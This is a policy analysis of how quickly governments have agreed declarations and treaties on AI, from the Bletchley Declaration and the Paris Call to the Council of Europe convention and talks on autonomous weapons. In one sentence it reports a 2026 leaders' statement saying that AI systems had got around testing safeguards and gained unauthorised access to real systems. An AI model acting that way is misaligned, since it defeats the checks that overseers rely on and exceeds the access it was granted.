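Korula included only treaties that had entered into force, so her averages are probably too low as well. For example, she left out the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states adopted in December 1982 but which did not take effect until November 1994.

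### Has treaty-making slowed down?

Much of this evidence is decades old, and states have since made fewer global treaties. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, counted between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 between 2000 and 2010. Kravik (2021), in *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, relies on these counts but mistakes the earlier ones for yearly totals, which makes the decline look much steeper than it was.

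A fall in the number of new treaties doesn't necessarily mean slower talks, since states may have already covered the obvious subjects or may be starting fewer negotiations. Kravik, a Norwegian government lawyer, disputes that explanation by going through the attempts that failed. For example, states have been negotiating a general convention on terrorism since 2000 and still disagree on how it should apply to armed groups in wartime. Kravik puts most of the blame on the great powers, which are losing influence and can't agree on new binding rules. Consensus rules in the UN committees on legal affairs and outer space make this worse, because any determined state can block a text.

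The law of the sea has done better. Kravik thinks this is because it gives small coastal states bargaining power and because negotiators have avoided forums that can act only by consensus. In 2006 a conference recommended a binding agreement to keep illegally caught fish out of ports, and three years later states adopted one. The agreement took another six and a half years to enter into force.

Treaty talks since 2021 have had mixed results. Kravik correctly expected a treaty on marine life in the high seas. States adopted it in June 2023, eight years after the General Assembly decided to develop a binding text and 19 years after it set up a working group. The treaty entered into force in January 2026. Kravik was too pessimistic about a UN convention on cybercrime. The Assembly had approved work on it in 2019 by only 79 votes to 60, and Kravik thought it highly unlikely to attract many states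 beyond its supporters. Five years later, the Assembly adopted the convention without a vote. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that talks on plastic pollution collapsed for a second time in August 2025, after 12 days without progress on the text.

Santiago Villalpando, a former head of the UN's Treaty Section, rejects the idea that treaty-making is in general decline. According to an AI-generated summary of his lecture, published by Kinsella (2025) in *Hard Law in Times of Liquid Modernity*, states now register 10,000 to 12,000 treaties a decade, about twice as many as between 1945 and 1970. Most everyday cooperation on matters such as tax and aviation still happens through treaties. This is compatible with Kravik's account, which concerns treaties open to all states, the kind most hindered by large numbers of participants and great-power disputes.

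Those obstacles can hold up non-binding texts too. In 1993 the General Assembly asked its outer space committee to treat debris in orbit as a priority. Despite widespread calls for binding rules, the committee produced only voluntary guidelines, which it did not adopt until 2007.

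## How quickly have states agreed declarations on AI?

Governments have agreed most of the main declarations on AI 5 to 15 months after announcing either the work or the summit that produced them. The Paris Call of November 2026 may have taken only a few weeks. All of these texts took less time than the 28 months Moser and Rose found for an average trade agreement. But governments promised much less in them, and hosts often published them without the agreement of some of the countries that matter most for AI.

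### Seven texts on one clock

Only the first two texts in the table had a formal mandate. For the next four, the start date is when a government publicly agreed to host the summit. The Paris Call had neither, so its start date is that of an earlier statement its signatories cite.

| Text | Start | Adoption | Months | Signatories | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2018, expert group set up | 22 May 2019 | 12 | 42 countries | US only |
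| G7 Hiroshima principles and code | 20 May 2023, leaders order the work | 30 October 2023 | 5 | 7 countries and the EU | US only |
| Bletchley Declaration | 7 June 2023, UK announces summit | 1 November 2023 | 5 | 28 countries and the EU | Both |
| Seoul Declaration | 1 November 2023, South Korea agrees to co-host | 21 May 2024 | 7 | 10 countries and the EU | US only |
| Paris statement | 1 November 2023, France agrees to host | 11 February 2025 | 15 | About 60, including the EU and the African Union Commission | China only |
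| New Delhi declaration | 11 February 2025, India offers to host | 21 February 2026 | 12 | 88 countries and international organisations | Both |
| Paris Call | 21 September 2026, earlier leaders' statement | 9 November 2026 | Under 2 | 9 governments and 9 or 10 companies | Neither |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, followed the most orderly procedure. Its digital policy committee set up a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's proposals into a draft in March, and ministers adopted it in May. The text contains five principles for trustworthy AI, on matters such as transparency, safety and accountability, and five recommendations to governments. Six countries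 outside the OECD joined its 36 members in supporting the text.

The OECD had also held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017, so the recorded 12 months leave out some of the preparation. The OECD's work then saved time for others. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text, weeks after the OECD adopted that text.

The G7 group of large democracies also built on the OECD principles. At the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders told ministers to set up a process on generative AI by the end of the year. Ministers agreed an outline in September, and the leaders published 11 guiding principles and a matching code of conduct on 30 October. Under the code, companies should test advanced systems before and after release, report what the systems can and can't do, and share information about incidents. The governments took on few duties themselves,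 which probably made the text easier to agree.

For the summit texts, the number of months is a poor measure of how hard the bargaining was, because the host picks a date and officials have to finish by then. France took three times as long as the UK mainly because it scheduled its summit much further ahead. The figures are therefore upper limits on negotiating time. Officials may have spent only the last few weeks on the wording.

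A fixed date also pressures officials to settle, as the approaching deadline did in the Kennedy Round. Leaders who travel to a summit generally want something to announce at the end.

Larger groups didn't take noticeably longer. The UK needed about the same time to get 29 signatories as the G7 needed for eight. Seven texts are too few to test whether group size affects negotiating time, but the effect may be weaker here than in trade talks because a host can publish a declaration with whichever governments are willing to sign, while a trade deal among ten countries usually needs all ten. Declarations aren't always agreed this quickly, though. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI went through a slower formal procedure.

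### How the UK finished in five months

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the Bletchley summit on 7 June 2023. He appointed two representatives to prepare it: Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat who had represented the UK in G7 and G20 negotiations. On 4 September the government published five aims for the summit and said that Clifford and Black were starting talks with other countries and AI companies, which left about eight weeks to agree a text.

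The UK hosted the Bletchley summit and, as hosts usually do, drafted the declaration. It had chosen the subject before other governments joined in. The first two of its five aims for the summit, a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and a process for working on them together, became the core of the declaration. The Guardian reported on 10 October 2023 that Sunak's advisers were trying to get world leaders to agree on a statement about the risks. The UK published the declaration on the first day of the summit, so officials must have settled the wording before most ministers arrived.

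The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and said developers of frontier AI have a strong responsibility to ensure its safety, including through testing.

The signatories were much vaguer about what governments would do, and their firmest plan was to meet again in 2024. Each government would develop policies suited to the risks, and they would work together "as appropriate" while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration set no level of capability or risk at which a government had to act. It did not require companies to submit models for testing, and it created no body to check compliance. It defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", so the definition would change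 as models improved.

This vagueness probably saved a lot of time. The EU was then finishing a binding AI law, the UK was avoiding new legislation, and the US had relied mainly on voluntary promises from companies. The declaration didn't require officials to reconcile these approaches, which they could not have done in eight weeks.

It also helped to bring in China. Sunak invited the Chinese government despite objections from some in his own party, including his predecessor Liz Truss. A few days before the summit, he argued that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who spoke at the opening session.

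The Bletchley Declaration's focus on safety made it easier for China to take part. Governments that disagree about surveillance or free speech can still share an interest in preventing accidents and stopping criminals from using AI to make weapons. The declaration mentions human rights, but it also has language on development and on including poorer countries, which China had been promoting. Six months later, the signatories of the Seoul Declaration called for the protection of democratic values. The ten countries involved were unlikely to object to this, but China would have found it harder to accept.

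The UK also handled the more sensitive business separately. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and companies, which backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. China was not listed as a supporter. The UK therefore got a broad statement that included China and a more practical one without it, instead of spending months trying to combine the two.

South Korea and the UK used a similar arrangement in May 2024. Ten leaders and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration at a video meeting, supporting rules that work across borders and cooperation between national AI safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement and planned to work on identifying when a model's risks would become severe. China took part in the ministers' meeting but signed neither text. At the summit, 16 companies separately agreed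 to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

### More time did not keep everyone on board

France had longer to prepare than any other summit host in the table, yet the United States and the United Kingdom, which had both signed at Bletchley and Seoul, refused to endorse its statement of February 2025. About 60 others endorsed it, including China and India.

The French text was much broader than the British one. Its signatories wanted to make AI safe, but also to make it more widely available, avoid concentrated markets, protect jobs, limit its environmental impact and strengthen international cooperation.

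The two governments that refused to sign, the UK and the US, seem to have had different objections. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions about national security. British officials denied that they were simply following Washington. The US was wary of international oversight in general, and Vice-President JD Vance warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. If these stated reasons were the real ones, no single change of wording would have satisfied both governments.

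The long preparation may even have hurt the chances of an American signature. France dealt with the Biden administration for most of those 15 months, but Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. If the summit had taken place a year after Bletchley, as first planned, the Biden administration would probably have signed a similar statement. A quick process is less likely to be interrupted by an election, although a new government can still ignore a declaration its predecessor signed.

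A year later, the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and the UK. India organised its summit around seven themes, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to computing power. The declaration's initiatives are voluntary and include a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making it trustworthy. On 20 February Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, said that more than 70 countries had signed and that he expected the total to pass 80. India published the declaration the next day with 88 signatories.

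The US was also willing to organise quick texts. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, the US and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity, favouring economic growth and cooperation on supply chains (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). So the Trump administration had no general objection to declarations on AI. Its choices fit a preference for texts about adoption and growth over texts about international oversight, though one refusal and two signatures are weak evidence.

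The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones in the table that both the US and China signed, and neither required much of governments. The Paris Call went further on safety and had far fewer signatories.

### Tracing the Paris Call

France issued the Paris Call on 9 November 2026, after a meeting chaired by President Emmanuel Macron. No government seems to have announced in advance that it would negotiate the text, so the length of the negotiation depends on which earlier event counts as the beginning.

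One candidate is the G7 summit that France hosted at Évian on 15–17 June 2026, less than five months before. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders, according to Tanner and colleagues. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process. The signatories of the Paris Call cite both the Évian meeting and the Hiroshima process as groundwork.

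They also cite a statement from 21 September, seven weeks before the Call. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives its full text and lists its supporters. The leaders and ministers wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked companies to introduce mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also said that governments should agree common standards and report serious incidents to each other, and that UN members should explore a new international institution. It could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI reached certain capability levels.

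The supporters came from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. Another country may have joined overnight, or the higher figure may count Finland twice, since both its president and its prime minister signed. The US, China, the UK, Japan, India and France were not among them. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence in its headline.

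The UN Security Council then discussed AI on 23 September. The next public sign of a French initiative came on 6 November, when Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron had invited researchers, practitioners and business figures to a meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November.

About 50 people took part, in Paris or by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. They included OpenAI head Sam Altman, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and Microsoft president Brad Smith, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also joined.

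The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents three areas of agreement as the result of "today's discussions". The participants are very unlikely to have written the text that day, because it contains separate promises for governments and developers, and careful qualifications that company lawyers would have wanted to check. French officials must have circulated a draft earlier, but they have not said when. The public evidence only narrows the time taken to between a few days and five months, and seven weeks is a reasonable middle estimate.

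The September statement probably helped governments agree the Paris Call quickly. Of the six governments on the Call's first list of signatories, all except France had already supported the statement, so they had agreed in principle to independent evaluation and incident reporting before Macron's meeting began. Counting only from 21 September also leaves out the work behind the Hiroshima code (2023) and the Seoul commitments (2024).

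### Who signed it?

Signatory counts differ because governments published lists at different times. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society bodies. It describes the statement as open to new endorsements and "being updated". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published the next day, lists nine governments and nine companies.

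| Group | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments on both lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six |
| Governments on one list only | None | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |
| Companies on both lists | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | The same nine |
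| Companies on one list only | Sakana AI | None |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The Dutch list's count of nine governments is better than the press figure of six, which was already out of date when it was published. Stanciuc reported six countries and ten companies on the evening of 10 November, several hours after the Dutch list came out.

The Dutch list gives 9 November as the date for all nine signatures, but some governments may have joined afterwards. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, does not mention a signing. It records that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, thanked Macron and described plans to work on international AI standards during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The number of participants also suggests late additions. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos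 y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), a story from the news agency EFE, reports that eight countries took part in the meeting. The nine signatories and the US make ten, so at least one government seems to have signed without taking part.

The absence of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is harder to explain. The company may have withdrawn, or someone may have left it out by mistake while updating the list. The Dutch page also omits the civil society supporters, so it may not be complete. The number of companies is therefore nine or ten.

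The governments also published slightly different texts. In the French and Dutch versions, the signatories want urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version, which may reproduce a slightly earlier draft, leaves out verification. This omission matters because verification, meaning ways to check that others are keeping their promises, is one of the most disputed subjects in arms control and AI policy. Treaty negotiators avoid such discrepancies by authenticating the text, but the organisers of the Paris Call seem to have skipped or rushed that step.

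### A narrower promise than in September

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The US government had at least heard the discussion, because Bessent was present. Google DeepMind and Meta had both sent executives to the Évian lunch in June, so France had been in contact with them too.

Still, the Call's looser format did more than save time, because it let some American developers join without their government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all signed and accepted commitments of their own. A treaty between states could have bound these companies only through the governments that joined it, and the US government, which has the most control over them, was not interested.

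The companies' commitments are uneven. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. Their promise of mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, is fairly concrete. But they agree to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". In September, the leaders of 20 countries had asked for mandatory testing.

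The idea of an international institution also became more modest. The signatories of the Paris Call agreed to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents, but did not mention a body to set standards or convene states when models crossed a threshold. They did add some practical measures that were not in the September statement, agreeing to publish evaluation results in a common format, create a public repository for them and offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

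The most likely reason for the softer language is that companies had to accept it. The September statement was a set of demands, mostly addressed to others, and it did not need the agreement of anyone who would have to pay for the testing. Alternatively, France may have preferred a softer text from the start, given that it had stayed out of the September statement.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the Paris Call lacks effective means of enforcement, and also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The wording largely supports CeSIA's criticism. The parties set no deadlines and appointed nobody to check whether companies disclose what they promised. They did commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards, but only those that national authorities establish or recognise, so the effect depends on how demanding each country's standards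 are.

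## How long have binding agreements on AI taken?

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, spent just under five years preparing and negotiating a treaty on AI. China and 28 other countries signed another AI treaty less than a year after China proposed it, but that treaty founds an organisation and appears to regulate very little. Talks on autonomous weapons have lasted 13 years without producing a treaty, or even a mandate to negotiate one.

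| Agreement | Start | Text completed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, including preparation | September 2019, study committee created | 17 May 2024 | 4 years and 8 months |
| Council of Europe convention, negotiation only | January 2022, negotiating committee takes over | 17 May 2024 | 2 years and 4 months |
| Autonomous weapons | November 2013, first mandate for talks | None | 13 years so far |
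| World AI Cooperation Organization | 26 July 2025, China's proposal | 16 July 2026 | Just under 12 months |

Most of the main declarations on AI took 5 to 15 months, so the quickest of these treaties falls within their range.

### Two years of study, then two of negotiation

In September 2019, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents member governments, created a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In December 2020, the new committee concluded that existing human rights law applied to AI but left gaps. It then consulted governments, companies and campaigners, and ended its work in December 2021 by proposing elements for a binding text.

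A new committee took over in January 2022, with instructions to finish by November 2023. It began discussing a first draft later in 2022 and settled the final wording on 14 March 2024, about four months late. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May.

The negotiation took 28 months, the same as Moser and Rose's average for a regional trade agreement. Fifty-seven states and the EU took part, and eleven of the states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, were not members of the Council. The trade evidence suggests that talks among so many parties should have taken far longer.

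Governments had already discussed an outline for two years, which probably helped. Negotiators were also writing a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the details for later. Its parties must make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must follow principles such as transparency, accountability and equality, but each government decides how. Delegates avoided another argument by closely following the OECD's definition of an AI system.

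This generality also meant that delegates did not have to start again when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost a year into the committee's work. A treaty with detailed rules for the AI products of early 2022 would have needed major changes before anyone could sign it.

### What the negotiators argued about

Part of the early delay came from the EU. Its 27 members make up more than half of the Council of Europe, and the European Commission wanted to negotiate for them. EU governments authorised this only in November 2022, so delegates could make little progress on substance for most of the first year. The EU was also writing its own AI Act and did not want to accept conflicting duties. Its legislators reached a deal on the Act in December 2023, and the convention was ready three months later. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the convention partly had to wait for the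 Act.

The hardest dispute was over private companies. The United States, with support from countries including Canada and the United Kingdom, wanted the convention to cover public authorities and let each state decide whether to include companies. The Commission wanted companies covered everywhere. The US had no general federal law on AI, and its negotiators probably did not want to promise one that Congress might refuse to pass.

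Under the compromise in Article 3, the convention's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Governments must also address the risks from other private uses of AI, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit its purpose. Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

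The compromise ended the argument in Strasbourg by letting each government decide how to cover private companies, and their choices already differ. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations. Norway said in September 2024 that it would apply the convention's obligations to private companies. Ukraine opted for other measures in May 2025. A year later the EU said it would apply the obligations through the AI Act, so it seems to have promised little beyond what its own law already required.

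Negotiators also disagreed about national security until late in the talks, and the December 2023 draft still contained alternative wordings. Under the final text, governments don't have to apply the convention when they use AI to protect national security, although they must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. The EU had little reason to resist these exemptions because the AI Act has similar ones.

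Campaign groups objected to both concessions but had limited influence over the wording. In early 2023, at the request of the US, the committee moved the drafting to a group open only to governments and the EU. Civil society observers could comment only in the wider meetings. This probably made the talks quicker, but it also kept the people most likely to oppose the exemptions out of the drafting.

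Council of Europe members could have adopted a stricter text, since the US had no vote in the Committee of Ministers and a two-thirds majority would have been enough. They seem to have preferred a weaker convention that the US might join.

### One ratification so far

The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 in Vilnius. The EU and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Israel, signed that day. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories after a year. Only four more countries had signed by 23 October 2026, when the Dutch register showed 21 signatures in all.

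At that date only the EU had ratified the convention. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, although some websites report that it is already in force. The EU's ratification should count towards the five, because the text refers to "signatories" and not to states, but it can't count towards the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council.

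The EU's participation also makes the second condition harder to meet. None of its 27 member states has signed separately, apparently because they leave the matter to the EU. That leaves 19 other Council members to supply the three ratifications, and 15 of them have signed:

| Group | Signed by 23 October 2026 | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council members outside the EU | 15 of 19 | 0 |
| EU member states, separately | 0 of 27 | 0 |
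| The EU itself | Yes | Yes |
| Countries outside the Council | 5 (Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay) | 0 |

Once the convention has the ratifications it needs, it takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, more than 32 months after adoption. In KEI's table, the median wait for treaties on subjects other than intellectual property was about 22 months.

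The EU took 20 months from signature to ratification, even though it already had a law covering most of its commitments. Countries that still have to decide how to regulate companies may well take longer. The US signed under the Biden administration but looks unlikely to ratify while the Trump administration remains wary of international oversight of AI. If it doesn't ratify, the concession on private companies that it asked for will have weakened the convention for everyone without bringing the US in.

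### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that limits arms such as landmines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. Three such meetings took place, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the end of 2016 the parties set up a formal group of government experts, which has continued under a series of mandates:

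| Date | What the parties asked for |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | A meeting "to discuss the questions" |
| December 2021 | "Possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "A set of elements of an instrument", whatever its legal nature |
| November 2026 | "An instrument" by 2028, with its legal status still open |

The group also struggled to agree on non-binding texts along the way. In 2019, six years after the first mandate, states endorsed 11 guiding principles. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, describes a session that ran until 3am and produced only a minimal text after Russia and the US objected to references to human control, among other things. The group then failed to agree on a report for the 2021 review conference, so its chair issued a personal summary, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights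 GGE on LAWS' work*.

Thirteen years overstates the effort involved, because the experts seldom meet. They had two five-day sessions a year from 2024 to 2026, so the whole 2023 mandate allowed about 30 days of formal talks. In 2025 the annual meeting of the parties, which sets the group's timetable, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. More meeting time would probably have helped with the drafting, but it could not have made an unwilling government agree.

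On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted by consensus a report that included elements for an instrument, their chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). More than 70 states said that month that they were ready to negotiate a binding text, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supports a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries then proposed that the November review conference open negotiations.

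*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed during the conference. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of the account concerns closed meetings, so it is best read as one side's version.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term few people seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol and later without that presumption.

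At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of these words, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

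*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but admitted that others might view it less favorably. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations to start by 2026.

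The change of verb may matter less than campaigners suggest. The UN General Assembly also told negotiators to "elaborate" the cybercrime convention, which became a binding treaty, but the Assembly said from the outset that the result would be a convention. The weapons mandate does not commit to a binding result, so Russia, the US or any other party can agree to two more years of drafting and then refuse a binding protocol.

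Timing a treaty from its mandate works poorly for autonomous weapons. States have spent 13 years discussing whether to negotiate a binding text, but nobody has given a mandate for one, so by this measure the negotiation has not started. A dataset of treaty negotiations would probably leave those years out.

A majority vote would very likely have opened negotiations, so lack of support is not the main obstacle. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported well over 86 supporters, the number equal to two thirds of the parties, though some of the 98 may not be parties. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. This would probably be quicker, but the treaty would not bind the military powers developing the most advanced weapons unless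 they joined.

### A new organisation in under a year

On 26 July 2025, China proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

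The 2025 proposal is a better guide to when work on this agreement began than the AI governance initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. That initiative was a statement of China's general positions. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of the initiative, and counting from its launch gives 33 months.

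The signing was deliberately timed for the day before Xi opened a large AI conference in Shanghai, where he announced the organisation. As with the AI summits, the host had set a deadline.

The agreement is almost certainly a treaty, and Stan (2026) calls it one in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation, which governments normally create by treaty. China has also ratified the agreement, and it would have no reason to ratify a declaration. The standing committee of its legislature (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026) approved the ratification on 6 November 2026, 16 weeks after the signing.

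It is less clear when the agreement takes legal effect. Xinhua described the signatories as founding members on the day they signed, and Xi announced the organisation's creation a day later, before any reported ratification. Neither announcement gave the number of ratifications required. In November a foreign ministry spokesman said China was the first country to ratify. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that he also said China would keep working to get the organisation up and running. This suggests that the organisation existed politically before it could do much, and perhaps before the agreement was in force.

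*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, presents China's ratification as a fast response to a technology that needs to be governed quickly. Sixteen weeks is quick compared with the EU's 20 months, but China was approving its own proposal for an organisation on its own territory, and its legislature does not oppose the government on such matters. The other signatories will be a better test of how long ratification takes.

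The members' duties seem to be light. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the organisation aims to promote international cooperation and steer AI in a beneficial, safe and equitable direction. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technology as an objective. In November, the spokesman emphasised practical cooperation and helping developing countries build their own AI skills and resources. None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models, restrict companies or change national law.

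Members of an international organisation usually have to help fund it and give its staff and property some legal protection. Officials have to agree on these obligations, as well as on voting rules and a headquarters. But these obligations are much easier to accept than limits on what a country's companies or armed forces may do with AI.

Light duties therefore probably explain part of the speed. An earlier Chinese proposal, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, offers a rough comparison. Xi suggested it in October 2013, and 50 countries signed its founding agreement in June 2015, almost 21 months later. Those countries had more to bargain over because they had to commit capital and divide up the votes. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that states can found an organisation faster when they have less at stake.

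The choice of participants must have mattered too. States in the weapons talks took six years to endorse non-binding principles, so undemanding content alone doesn't guarantee speed. Every party to the weapons convention had a veto, while China needed only the governments that liked its plan. Other governments could stay out without delaying the rest, or sign later. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by November the organisation had 38 founding members.

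The United States is not one of them. China is home to leading AI developers but has not announced any limits on them as part of its membership.

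## Is it legal form that makes declarations quicker?

Legal form probably explains only a small part of why declarations take less time to negotiate. The content of the text, the number of states with a veto and the pressure to act all seem to matter more. States have finished some treaties within months and spent decades on at least one declaration. But form makes a large difference after adoption, because only treaties have to wait for ratifications.

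### Why a simple comparison misleads

Governments don't choose between treaties and declarations at random. If they use declarations mostly for subjects where they already agree or plan to promise little, declarations will look quick even if making a text non-binding saves no time.

Suppose states hold 200 negotiations. Half are on easy subjects and take 10 months each, and half are on hard subjects and take 40 months each, regardless of the text's legal form. States write declarations on most of the easy subjects and treaties on most of the hard ones.

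| | Easy subjects (10 months) | Hard subjects (40 months) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | 80 | 20 | 16 months |
| Treaties | 20 | 80 | 34 months |

In this example, treaties take 18 months longer than declarations on average, even though legal form has no effect. The gap disappears when treaties are compared only with declarations on equally difficult subjects.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. States sometimes settle for a non-binding text because a subject is too contentious for a treaty, as they did with debris in orbit. Declarations would then include some of the hardest negotiations, and a simple comparison of negotiating times would hide any time the non-binding form saves. Kaminski and Yanisky-Ravid (2014), in *The Marrakesh Treaty for Visually Impaired Persons*, argue that soft law is better suited to subjects on which states have vague aspirations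 and may need to experiment than to those on which they already share a detailed consensus. If governments choose on that basis, declarations will tend to have looser wording, which is quicker to agree, but will also tend to address less settled questions, which take longer. It is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

Urgency can also make legal form look like the reason declarations are quick. A government that wants something to announce at a summit in five months may choose a declaration without ever considering a treaty, and the same deadline keeps the talks short. Membership also affects speed, because summit hosts can go ahead without unwilling governments, which treaty negotiators often can't do.

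A fair test would give the same states the same wording and assign the legal form at random. Nobody will run that experiment, so the best available evidence comes from pairs of texts with similar wording or many of the same states, and from exceptions to the usual pattern, such as quick treaties and slow declarations.

### Two AI texts from late 2019

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, started work on AI two months after the Council of Europe did. In November 2019 its General Conference asked for an instrument on the ethics of AI "in the form of a recommendation", to be ready for the next conference in 2021 (UNESCO, *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*). UNESCO appointed 24 experts in March 2020, ActuIA reports. After months of negotiation, governments had agreed on a draft by 2 July 2021 (announcement in India Education Diary, *AI Ethics*). The General Conference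 adopted the recommendation on 24 November 2021 (UNESCO, *Ethics of artificial intelligence*).

The recommendation took 24 months and the Council of Europe's convention took 56, so choosing a non-binding text seems to have saved more than two and a half years.

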